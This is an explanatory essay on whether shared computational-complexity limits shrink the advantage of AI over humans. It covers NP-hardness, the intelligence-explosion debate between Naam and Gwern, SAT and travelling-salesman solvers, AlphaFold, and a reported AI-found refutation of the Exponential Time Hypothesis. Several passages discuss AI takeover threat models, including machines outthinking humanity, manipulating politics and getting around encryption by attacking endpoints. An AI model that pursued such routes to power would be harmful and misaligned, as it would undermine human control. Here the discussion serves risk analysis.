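# Whether shared computational limits neutralize the intelligence gap between AI and humans

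## What is the argument from shared computational limits?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Many of its best-known results concern planning, scheduling and search, which any intelligent agent has to do. Some critics of AI risk have used these results to make the intractability argument: because important problems are computationally hard, a much more intelligent agent will achieve only slightly more than a less intelligent one. The usual answer, the relative-advantage reply, is that humans face the same limits, so outcomes depend on who does better within them. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what it implies for a contest between agents with the same limits.

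### What it means for a problem to be hard

In this theory, a problem is a family of questions, and an instance is one of those questions. For example, finding the shortest delivery route is a problem, and finding tomorrow's shortest route through forty particular addresses is an instance of it. Theorists rate a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the instance, n. A good sorting method needs roughly n log n steps, so sorting stays practical for almost any list. Some methods for other tasks need twice as many steps each time n rises by one.

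The 3-SAT problem shows the effect of that doubling. The task is to determine whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause, where each clause has three terms. Suppose a formula requires that at least one of x, y and z is true, that at least one is false, that x equals y, and that y equals z. No choice works, and a person can see this quickly because three variables allow only eight choices. With n variables there are 2^n. A machine that checks a billion choices a second can check every choice for 30 variables in about a second, but needs about 36 years for 60 variables. In the same 36 years, a machine a thousand times faster could handle only 70. The intractability argument generalizes from cases like this one.

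Scott Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) sets out the formal terms. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check that quickly, even if finding the proof takes far longer. For example, it is easy to check that a proposed airline schedule meets a profit target, but the number of possible schedules is astronomical. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, are both NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast method for all cases of either. Most computer scientists, including Aaronson, have believed that none exists (P ≠ NP), but this remains the field's central open question.

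A hardness theorem rules out less than its name suggests. If P ≠ NP, no general method solves every instance of 3-SAT quickly. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes, in a discussion of AI and cryptography, that such limits concern guarantees across all inputs and do not make each individual instance unsolvable. Hardness theorems also usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a given size, and the average instance may be much easier. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of merge sort, which has a better worst-case guarantee than Quicksort but is usually slower on the lists people actually sort. Finally, these theorems describe how running time grows as the input size n approaches infinity, and they leave out the constant factors that separate a slow machine from a fast one.

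Complexity theory has some practical bearing on what AI and humans can do. Aaronson reports a strong correlation in practice between problems with polynomial-time methods and problems that people can solve efficiently, and he points out that all of cryptography depends on search problems that stay hard in ordinary use. He also suspects that experience misleads us here, because we never attempt the searches we know to be hopeless. For example, no one runs a brute-force search for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia, though checking a candidate would be simple. Some writers still conclude that the theory has no practical bearing. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a widely discussed forum post, argues this for both AI and human capabilities, because an agent can exploit a regularity in the instance at hand, accept an approximation, or sidestep the problem. A commenter on the post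 worried that in long plans each approximation introduces some uncertainty, and the uncertainties accumulate.

### The argument in Naam and Myhrvold

The most often cited version of the argument comes from the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. It first ran in early 2014 as a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, and drew a friendly rebuttal from Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam argued against the "hard takeoff", a scenario in which each AI designs a smarter one, more quickly each time, until a godlike intelligence appears almost at once. He thought this was almost certainly wrong because most real-world problems do not scale linearly, so doubling the effort does not double the progress.

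Naam's main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, and the field is still hard. An exact model of a molecule requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which becomes intractable beyond a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, and even the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to the square of the system's size. Naam reasoned that if designing minds is similar, each generation of AI will improve on the last by less. In his illustrative model, the gains shrink toward zero after an overall doubling. He also cited corporations as evidence. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant.

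The technologist Nathan Myhrvold wrote about jobs in his Scientific American essay *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, which discusses why digital computers did not make mathematicians obsolete. NASA once employed human "computers" to do arithmetic by hand. Machines took over that work, but the agency's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the former human computers, because each gain in computing opened new problems that needed human ingenuity. Since theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, Myhrvold expected that people able to push back the boundary of what is computationally hard would not run short of work.

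That inference has become less convincing. A theorem that a problem is hard for every algorithm gives humans no advantage on it, and AI systems are now finding faster algorithms for hard problems themselves. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The result left P versus NP open. Gwern had already found a problem within the essay itself. Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI were chess and Go, which are computationally hard in the same sense that he expected to protect mathematics.

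The argument still has academic defenders. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, which introduces a paper for the journal *Philosophia Mathematica*, bases its skepticism about AI in mathematics on results such as the NP-completeness of satisfiability. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on NP-hardness. It grants that more computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess, but argues that open-ended tasks contain an irreducible uncertainty, so even very capable systems may not substantially outperform human experts on them. Objections to the complexity argument do not refute this version.

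### The chain of premises

Gwern wrote the argument out in eight steps, filling gaps left by Naam and Myhrvold, neither of whom had laid it out step by step. The argument depends mainly on the first five steps, each of which is a claim that can be checked separately.

| Premise | What it claims | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as the NP-hard problems | Are the problems that matter as hard as the worst case? Can restating a problem, or changing the rules, avoid the search? Is computation the bottleneck, or is information? |
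| 2 | Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes | Are real instances, or good approximations to them, out of reach at large sizes? |
| 3 | The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others | How large a gap can two minds have on the same hard problem? |
| 4 | Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward | How does a small edge turn into wins? Does unpredictability erase it? |
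| 5 | Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences | Do small advantages compound? How large a head start can skill overcome? |

Step 6 is the claim that, given the premises, an AI that becomes the best agent will solve slightly larger problems, collect slightly larger rewards and change little in the long run. This assumes there is a clear best agent, which becomes less obvious when human rivals have AI tools of their own. Step 7 is the claim that if each AI has only small effects, all of them together do too. Step 8 is the conclusion that the arrival of AI will have only small long-term consequences.

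Gwern considers the argument valid but rejects each of the first five premises as questionable or false. Step 7 is also weak. Producing a world-class human Go player takes a pool of millions of children and about fifteen years of training, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a trained Go program. A world with billions of human-level minds running on pocket devices would be very different from ours, even if none of those minds could solve harder problems than people can.

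The argument fails if any of its steps fails, which makes it easy to attack, and the critics may never have held all of them. Naam did not hold them all. He argued against a sudden takeoff, but wrote in the same essay that human-level digital minds would be possible and "a pretty tremendous thing". Myhrvold predicted that human work would continue, which is compatible with enormous change. Step 8 is Gwern's extension of their reasoning. Refuting a step shows only that complexity theory does not establish the conclusion; AI's advantage could still turn out to be small for some other reason.

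### The relative-advantage reply

Gwern takes the core of the reply from a survey by Aaronson, who writes that P versus NP is highly relevant to AI but not to the differences between humans and machines. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computation, and plausibly to human brains as well. To defeat humanity, robots would only have to outthink us, using heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee) less flawed than the ones evolution gave us. They would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Aaronson adds that a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not ensure one.

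Aaronson made much the same case earlier in a blog post, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. He writes that P ≠ NP suggests that machines which overtake us will have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, "any more than we do today." He calls it a common misunderstanding to think it means computers can never replace human mathematicians. Human mathematics is hit-or-miss, and mathematicians succeed by using inherited heuristics and choosing questions that connect to what they already understand. Their success shows that an agent can achieve a great deal without a solution to the general problem.

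In the same post, Aaronson gives the competitive form of the reply, observing that the goal is often not the best solution but "just a better solution than your competitors." He adds that people who explicitly ask for an optimal solution tend to run into the hard instances, a qualification that advocates of the reply tend to leave out. So the reply is strongest where agents compete and any advantage is enough, and weakest for tasks where a near miss is a failure, such as recovering an encryption key.

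### Three things "neutralize" could mean

Someone who says that shared limits neutralize the intelligence gap may mean only that AI is not omnipotent, so no machine can do some tasks. They may instead mean that AI performs only slightly better than humans at the tasks both attempt, or that AI's advantage, whatever its size, changes outcomes only slightly.

Shared limits establish that AI is not omnipotent, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, states that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and lists complexity among its limits, alongside physics, logic and incomplete observation. The report adds that such limits make it hard to predict whether a concrete capability, such as curing ageing, is possible. No computer will complete the exhaustive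 search that perfect chess requires, but this matters little because programs using heuristics play extremely strong chess with a tiny fraction of the computation.

The other two meanings need more than a shared limit, because agents subject to the same limit may be close in ability or far apart. In a parable by Gwern, two worms with 302 neurons each debate whether a larger-brained creature could ever threaten them. The skeptical worm argues that navigating a maze is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would be nearly worthless. The other replies that this is a fact about mazes, and that maze-solvers might still differ from one another by any amount. The parable shows that the argument proves too much, since worms could have used it equally well to dismiss larger-brained creatures. It doesn't show that humans are as far below the limit as worms are.

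Complexity theory does not establish that the performance gap is small (premise 3) or that its consequences are small (premises 4 and 5), because it does not compare agents or measure reward. Supporters therefore need other evidence. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, offered some from chess. Over more than thirty years, exponential growth in computing and similar growth in the quality of algorithms produced only a linear rise in the Elo rating of chess programs. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%.) The post called it very plausible that designing intelligent machines has the same diminishing returns. The chess record is evidence about how much computing and algorithmic improvement each further gain requires. But Elo measures results against opponents, so a program whose rating rises linearly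 still gets steadily further ahead of a human whose rating stays the same.

Genewein and colleagues describe the kind of theorem that would help the skeptics more, one that identifies problems that are hard both to solve and to approximate well. Aaronson's survey reports such results: for many NP problems, no polynomial-time method can come within a reasonable factor of the right answer unless P = NP. These are again worst-case results about general methods, and they also apply to humans, so they don't establish how large the gap between AI and humans is.

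### A complexity theorist's objection

In 2016 lazygraduatestudent, a Reddit user who studied complexity theory, agreed that AI could be deadly but objected to the treatment of complexity in Gwern's essay. The student accepted the usual caveats about worst cases and constant factors, but wrote that many problems are hard in practice, and for good theoretical reasons. Predicting chaotic systems may be one such problem. Another is working out who wins, and by how much, from a randomly chosen Go position, which a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not manage before the heat death of the universe. An AI trying to predict how the world would respond to its political maneuvers might face a similarly impossible task.

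The student used cryptography as an example of a shared limit that helps the weaker side. If two people build simple devices that run only a text editor and an encryption program, and connect them with a wire, then on standard assumptions even a superintelligence could not read their messages without physical access to a device. Gwern answered that attackers rarely break the mathematics. Intelligence agencies attack the endpoints instead, by stealing keys, implanting hardware and compromising laptops. The student replied that this still helps the defenders, because they know what they have to guard. Both points seem right. Computational hardness can protect a particular channel, but an opponent who cannot break the cipher will look for another way to get the messages.

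They also disagreed about whether human intelligence is a threshold. The student suggested that any mind able to reason formally can work through every strategy, given paper and enough time, so an AI might be more like a very fast human than a god. Gwern objected that humans lack the time and memory. Gwern argued that a notepad does not replace another hundred billion neurons, and that understanding a rival at a millionth of its speed would do little to help control it.

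On Go, the student gave the relative-advantage reply that an AI that cannot solve the game can still crush human players, because "if the task is hard, humans can't do it either." Gwern, who was on the same side, thought this too quick. Even if neither AI nor humans can solve a hard problem, they may be about equally good at it, as Naam's argument requires. The reply needs evidence that one can be much better than the other.

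## How large a gap can two minds have on the same hard problem?

Two agents working on the same exponential problem can differ in speed and in search method. A modest difference in method can matter much more than even a very large difference in speed, which has little effect.

### Speed and method

When a problem with n variables takes 2^n steps, as 3-SAT does by brute force, an agent with a budget of B steps can handle log₂ B variables. Multiplying the budget by k adds log₂ k variables, so a thousandfold increase adds only about 10 and a billionfold increase only about 30. A person who checked one combination a second for a year could check every combination of about 25 variables, and a machine a billion times faster could manage about 55 in the same time. Premise 3, the claim that the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than the others, is based on this arithmetic.

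The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* applies the same reasoning to language models. Their answers improve when they use more computation to think, but charts of the improvement put computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last. A user can afford to double the computation only so many times. In the comments, the author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances."

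A better method changes the growth rate. If the number of steps grows as c^n, the largest size solvable in B steps is log B / log c, so lowering c multiplies the solvable size instead of adding to it. In 3-SAT, for example, a search can split any clause into three cases: the first term is true, the first is false and the second is true, or the first two are false and the third is true. These cases settle one, two and three variables respectively, and they skip the combination in which all three terms are false. Repeating the step on what remains gives a search that grows as about 1.84^n. Better algorithms had lowered the guarantee for 3-SAT to roughly 1.3^n before October 2026.

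| Steps needed | Size solvable with 10^12 steps | Size solvable with 10^15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | about 40 | about 50 |
| 1.84^n | about 45 | about 57 |
| 1.3^n | about 105 | about 132 |
| n² | 1 million | about 32 million |

The 1.3^n method handles 105 variables in 10^12 steps, while brute force would need about 4 × 10^19 times as many. The better method also makes extra hardware more useful, since a thousandfold increase adds 26 variables instead of 10. Agents under the same limit can therefore have very different reach if they use different methods, though a difference in speed alone matters little. Premise 3 holds for exponential problems when all agents search in about the same way, but complexity theory gives no reason to expect that they will. Agents may find better methods by restating the problem, and many real instances are easier than the worst case these figures describe.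 However, an algorithm works equally well for anyone who has a copy, so a gap in method lasts only until the rival learns it.

Theorists once thought the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) roughly limited how far methods for 3-SAT could improve. It implied that in a running time of c^n, where n is the number of variables, c could never fall below some fixed number greater than 1, so no method could increase the solvable size by more than a constant factor. Anthropic's algorithm, which also counts a formula's solutions, removed that limit, but a weaker one may remain. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider a 1990 conjecture called the Satisfiability Hypothesis still plausible. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. If the conjecture is true, the time needed to solve the hardest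 formulas grows almost exponentially, and large increases in computing power will continue to allow only small increases in solvable size.

### Constant factors and more hardware

The constant factors that growth rates leave out can be large. Methods that take n² and 1,000n² steps grow at the same rate, but the first finishes a thousand times sooner. Gwern points out that careful programming, specialised hardware (such as graphics processors or single-purpose chips) and good use of fast memory can improve performance by several orders of magnitude. He concludes that an agent with these advantages could handle inputs several times larger than its rivals could.

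How much larger a problem a faster mind can solve depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's size, n. For a method that takes n² steps, a thousandfold gain in speed allows inputs about 32 times larger. The same gain takes an agent only from 40 variables to 50 if the method takes 2^n steps. Naam's chemistry example is of the first kind, since the fastest approximations there scale as n².

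Constant factors can also cancel the benefit of a better growth rate, and the algorithms that refuted ETH are an extreme case. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which eventually beats c^n for every c above 1. It calculates that no algorithm of this type improves on the best older method for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A model from OpenAI found a different refutation in the same week. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that this algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. AI systems found methods that had eluded human theorists since 1999, which is good evidence that AI and humans can differ in their ability to discover methods, but these methods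 give nobody an advantage on any formula that could be written down.

An agent can also acquire more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, investment about 2.5 times and the efficiency of AI algorithms about 3 times. They multiply these and round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. If all of that increase went into a 2^n search, the search could handle about 33 more variables. On an n² problem, the same increase would allow inputs 100,000 times larger.

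The forum post's point about money also has to account for falling prices. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing, which would bring a billion-dollar workload down to about a thousand dollars in a decade. At that rate, a user with a constant budget could double the computation twice a year. Each doubling might still bring only a small gain, but the user would not run out of money after a fixed number of doublings.

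### Naam's 70 percent

Naam argued that each generation of AI would improve on the last by less, so AI would not reach "escape velocity." If designing intelligence is an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The figure follows if a designer of intelligence I does I units of work in a fixed period, and designing a mind of intelligence J from scratch takes J² units. If the team's intelligence is set at 1, the AI's is 2, so the AI does 2 units of work in that period. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is √2/2, or about 0.71, times the AI's own intelligence.

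These assumptions conflict with the example's starting point. A team of intelligence 1 does 1 unit of work in one period, which is enough to build a mind of intelligence 1, but Naam's team has already built one of intelligence 2. For the team to have done that in one period, building a mind of intelligence J must take J²/4 units of work. The AI, which does 2 units, can then build a successor of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83, which makes the successor about 41% more intelligent than the AI.

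Naam's follow-up post, which Gwern quotes at length, used this second scale. Paul Baumbart, a reader, charted what happens if a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2, under various assumptions about how difficulty rises. With quadratic difficulty, each generation's intelligence is twice the square root of the previous generation's, so the sequence approaches 4: 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67. Naam took the charts to show that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents runaway growth.

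Gwern objected that the 70% figure makes no sense taken literally, because an AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. More importantly, Gwern objected that the follow-up model holds computation fixed. Naam acknowledged that the charts left out new hardware, and this omission produces the ceiling. In the quadratic case, a mind of intelligence 2 could design one of intelligence 4 by working for two periods instead of one, and that mind could design one of intelligence 8 in four periods. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but there is no upper bound. If the hardware also doubles with each generation, every doubling takes the same time.

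Gwern also considers "escape velocity" a straw man. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of an intelligence explosion, cared that growth would carry machines past human ability, and their idea did not require that growth to continue forever. A process with diminishing returns can pass human ability before it levels off. In the quadratic model, it levels off at four times the intelligence of the entire team.

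Naam's reasoning still counts somewhat against the hard takeoff he was criticising. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence and hardware stays fixed, progress slows with every generation. But he chose the square by analogy with chemistry, and an analogy cannot establish how hard minds are to design.

Animal brains offer indirect evidence about diminishing returns. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as intelligent, and that humans have about 113 times as many as cats. Each added neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure, however. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but many of those neurons control a very large body, so how a brain uses its neurons must also matter.

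### Are the limits shared?

Everything so far assumes that humans and machines face the same limits, which some critics of AI deny. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known formal attempt to challenge that assumption. It claims to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. The researchers accept that human thought is a form of computation, and their proof allows for the possibility that all of it runs efficiently. They think the hard part is finding the program.

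Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance. The search only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability.

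The proof connects AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives examples of inputs and outputs, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The solver has to determine which is true. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, the solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. The solver would choose the first case if a program beat chance and the second if repeated attempts failed. That would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, contradicting Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

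Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof changes the problem partway through. AI-by-Learning starts out as learning from human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that can learn from any examples an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour is much more structured. Records of chess games, for example, reflect the rules. The mathematics would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labelled photographs", so the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of images, even though they learned to do so years ago.

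This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern of this general kind, which is a worst-case result. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and account for the built-in biases that suit learning systems to some patterns, as convolutional networks are suited to images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and his objection leaves open whether current systems fail rigorous tests of human-likeness.

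*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, also published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though van Rooij and Guest have continued to criticise psychology's use of AI. In a Radboud University article about their 2026 paper on the subject, van Rooij warns researchers against treating AI as a "cheat code".

Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument overlooks that a problem can be hard in general and still have easy instances, a point Guerzhoy's own rebuttal relies on. Evolution may have faced an easy instance, in which case engineers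 might face one too.

Even a valid version of the theorem would not settle how far AI could surpass humans, because the theorem is about imitating them. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster would do badly on a test of whether it plays like a person.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue more broadly, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. They conclude that machines will never have the abilities needed in open-ended environments, where past patterns are an unreliable guide to the future. They attribute much of AI's apparent progress to flawed benchmarks and to test questions that leaked into training data. Leaked questions cannot explain the refutation of ETH, since nobody had the answer, and Anthropic's version has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check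 each step. But a mathematical problem has fixed rules and a checkable answer, so we cannot judge from this success how well AI can handle the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

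## Are the problems that matter as hard as the worst case?

Engineers routinely solve large instances of hard problems, which seems to contradict premise 2 of the intractability argument, that agents can solve such problems only at small sizes. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, introduces NP-hardness with a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster general method. Yet in 2014 Ryan Rossi and colleagues reported a program that took about 20 minutes to find the largest such group in a social network with 1.8 billion links. Most people in such a network have too few friends to belong to a large group, so the program can discard them early. It has no good guarantee of speed on arbitrary networks,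 but it only had to handle the kind that people form.

### Why SAT solvers usually succeed

Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, and Gwern notes that planning problems translated into SAT can have millions of variables and clauses. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. For example, if a clause requires that x or y is true and x is false, then y must be true. When two consequences contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction back to the choices that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. If the combination involves only five variables, the new clause rules out 1/32 of all possible assignments, however many other variables the formula has.

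To find out which formulas are hard, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque, in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), generated random 3-SAT formulas with different numbers of clauses per variable and measured how much work a standard solver did. The work peaked sharply at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half the formulas have a solution. With fewer clauses there are many solutions, and the solver soon finds one. With more, wrong guesses quickly lead to contradictions. Near the peak, the solver can work for a long time before a wrong guess leads to a contradiction.

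Counting solutions shows roughly where the peak should be. A random three-term clause rules out one-eighth of the 2^n possible assignments, so m clauses leave an average of 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. That average drops below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable, so well beyond that point almost no formula has a solution. The actual threshold is lower, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull the average up.

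Even close to the threshold, at about 4.2 clauses per variable, survey propagation finds solutions to random formulas with a million variables. Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina adapted the method from the physics of disordered materials in 2002. Proving that a formula has no solution is harder. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for random formulas well above the threshold, proofs of the kind CDCL solvers produce are exponentially long. The exponent shrinks as clauses are added, so the hard band is narrow for small formulas but has a long tail above the threshold.

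Formulas from industry have structure that random ones lack. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman gave one account of this structure in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). A backdoor is a small set of variables that, once they have the right values, let a fast procedure solve the rest of the formula without guessing. In a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables and 437,431 clauses, they found a backdoor of 12 variables. A solver given those 12 would have at most 4,096 combinations to try and would finish almost immediately.

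The formula doesn't mark which 12 variables matter, and there are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 from 6,783. A solver therefore has to use rules of thumb to pick influential variables, and restart when a search goes badly. These methods work well on industrial formulas. In hard random formulas, the smallest backdoors seem to contain roughly 30% of the variables, which would help explain why CDCL solvers can fail on random formulas with several hundred variables even though they handle industrial ones with millions.

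### Long routes and noisy data

The travelling salesman problem has a similar record. Gwern mentions a solved instance with 85,900 cities, each a point on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues used a program called Concorde to prove that they had the shortest tour.

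Concorde finds the shortest tour by narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower limit on its length. A heuristic improves a tour by exchanging a few links at a time, and the length of the best tour so far is the upper limit. For the lower limit, the program drops the requirement that the links form a single tour. This leaves a linear program, in which the total length and the constraints are weighted sums, and which computers can solve quickly. Its answer cannot be longer than the shortest tour. The program then raises the lower limit by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies but the current answer violates. When it runs out of useful constraints, it splits the problem into cases. When the two limits are equal, the best tour found is optimal.

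The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Nearly all of it went into proving that the tour was the shortest possible, because Keld Helsgaun's heuristic had already found it. A delivery company competing with another doesn't need that proof, and can use a tour slightly longer than the shortest. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of optimal by 2007.

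The simplex method, which Concorde uses to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, improving the answer each time. On practical problems it usually finishes in a modest number of steps, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples in which it visits all 2^d corners, where d is the number of variables. With 50 variables, that is about 10^15 corners.

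Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2001 with smoothed analysis. They took any instance, even the worst one, added a little random noise to its numbers, and asked how long the method takes on average. For a version of the simplex method, they proved that the expected number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size and of 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Slow instances must therefore be rare, since a small random change almost always turns one into an instance the method solves quickly. Real-world measurements already contain noise. For n constraints and d variables, the original bound was on the order of n^86 d^55 / σ^30, which is far too large to predict running times. In 2018, Daniel Dadush and Sophie Huiberts reduced it to roughly d²√(log n) / σ² + d³(log n)^1.5.

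This explanation doesn't apply to every problem. Linear programming is not NP-hard, and other methods solve it in guaranteed polynomial time. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved that, for a broad class of optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, noise makes a problem easy only if it was already easy whenever its numbers were small. The travelling salesman problem stays hard with small numbers, so on standard assumptions noise alone cannot explain the 85,900-city result. The geometry of the instance probably explains it, because it made the linear program's lower limit very close to the true length from the start.

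### Proteins

Naam's follow-up post listed "some important scenarios of protein folding" among exponentially difficult problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually the one with the lowest energy. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model, where the chain lies on a cubic grid and each unit either attracts or repels water.

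Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicts the structures of most natural proteins well. In 2020 it entered CASP14, a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

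There is no contradiction, because Berger and Leighton's theorem covers every possible sequence and organisms use very few of them. Evolution favours sequences that fold quickly and reliably, since a misfolded protein is usually useless and may be harmful. If a sequence encoded a very hard instance, the molecule itself would not reach its lowest-energy shape in any useful time. Evolution has therefore removed many of the hard cases from natural proteins.

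AlphaFold also doesn't carry out the search that the theorem is about. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined, and it compares each new sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. Its first predictions for human proteins were confident for only 58% of amino-acid positions, partly because many of the others have no fixed shape.

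Naam was right that simulating the physics exactly takes an enormous amount of computation. But that turned out to be a poor guide to when anyone would be able to predict the structures.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of these successes changed the worst case, but in October 2026 AI systems changed it for 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that the hardest formulas with n variables take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers studied the hypothesis because so many other hardness results followed from it. For example, it implied that trying every group of k people is essentially the best possible way to find k mutual friends among n people.

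According to Anthropic, its Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million output tokens (word fragments). The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on October 26, also with a Lean proof, and Anthropic's paper appeared the next day. OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT, where each clause has k terms, for every fixed k in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor.

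This bound multiplies n by log log n / √log n, which eventually drops below any constant c, but very slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and generously assumes that the constant hidden by the O is 1.

| Number of variables, n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |
| 2^131071 | 0.05 |

The best older methods for 3-SAT take about 1.3^n steps, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.38. Even with the generous assumption, the new bound doesn't fall to 0.38 until there are around 2^600 variables.

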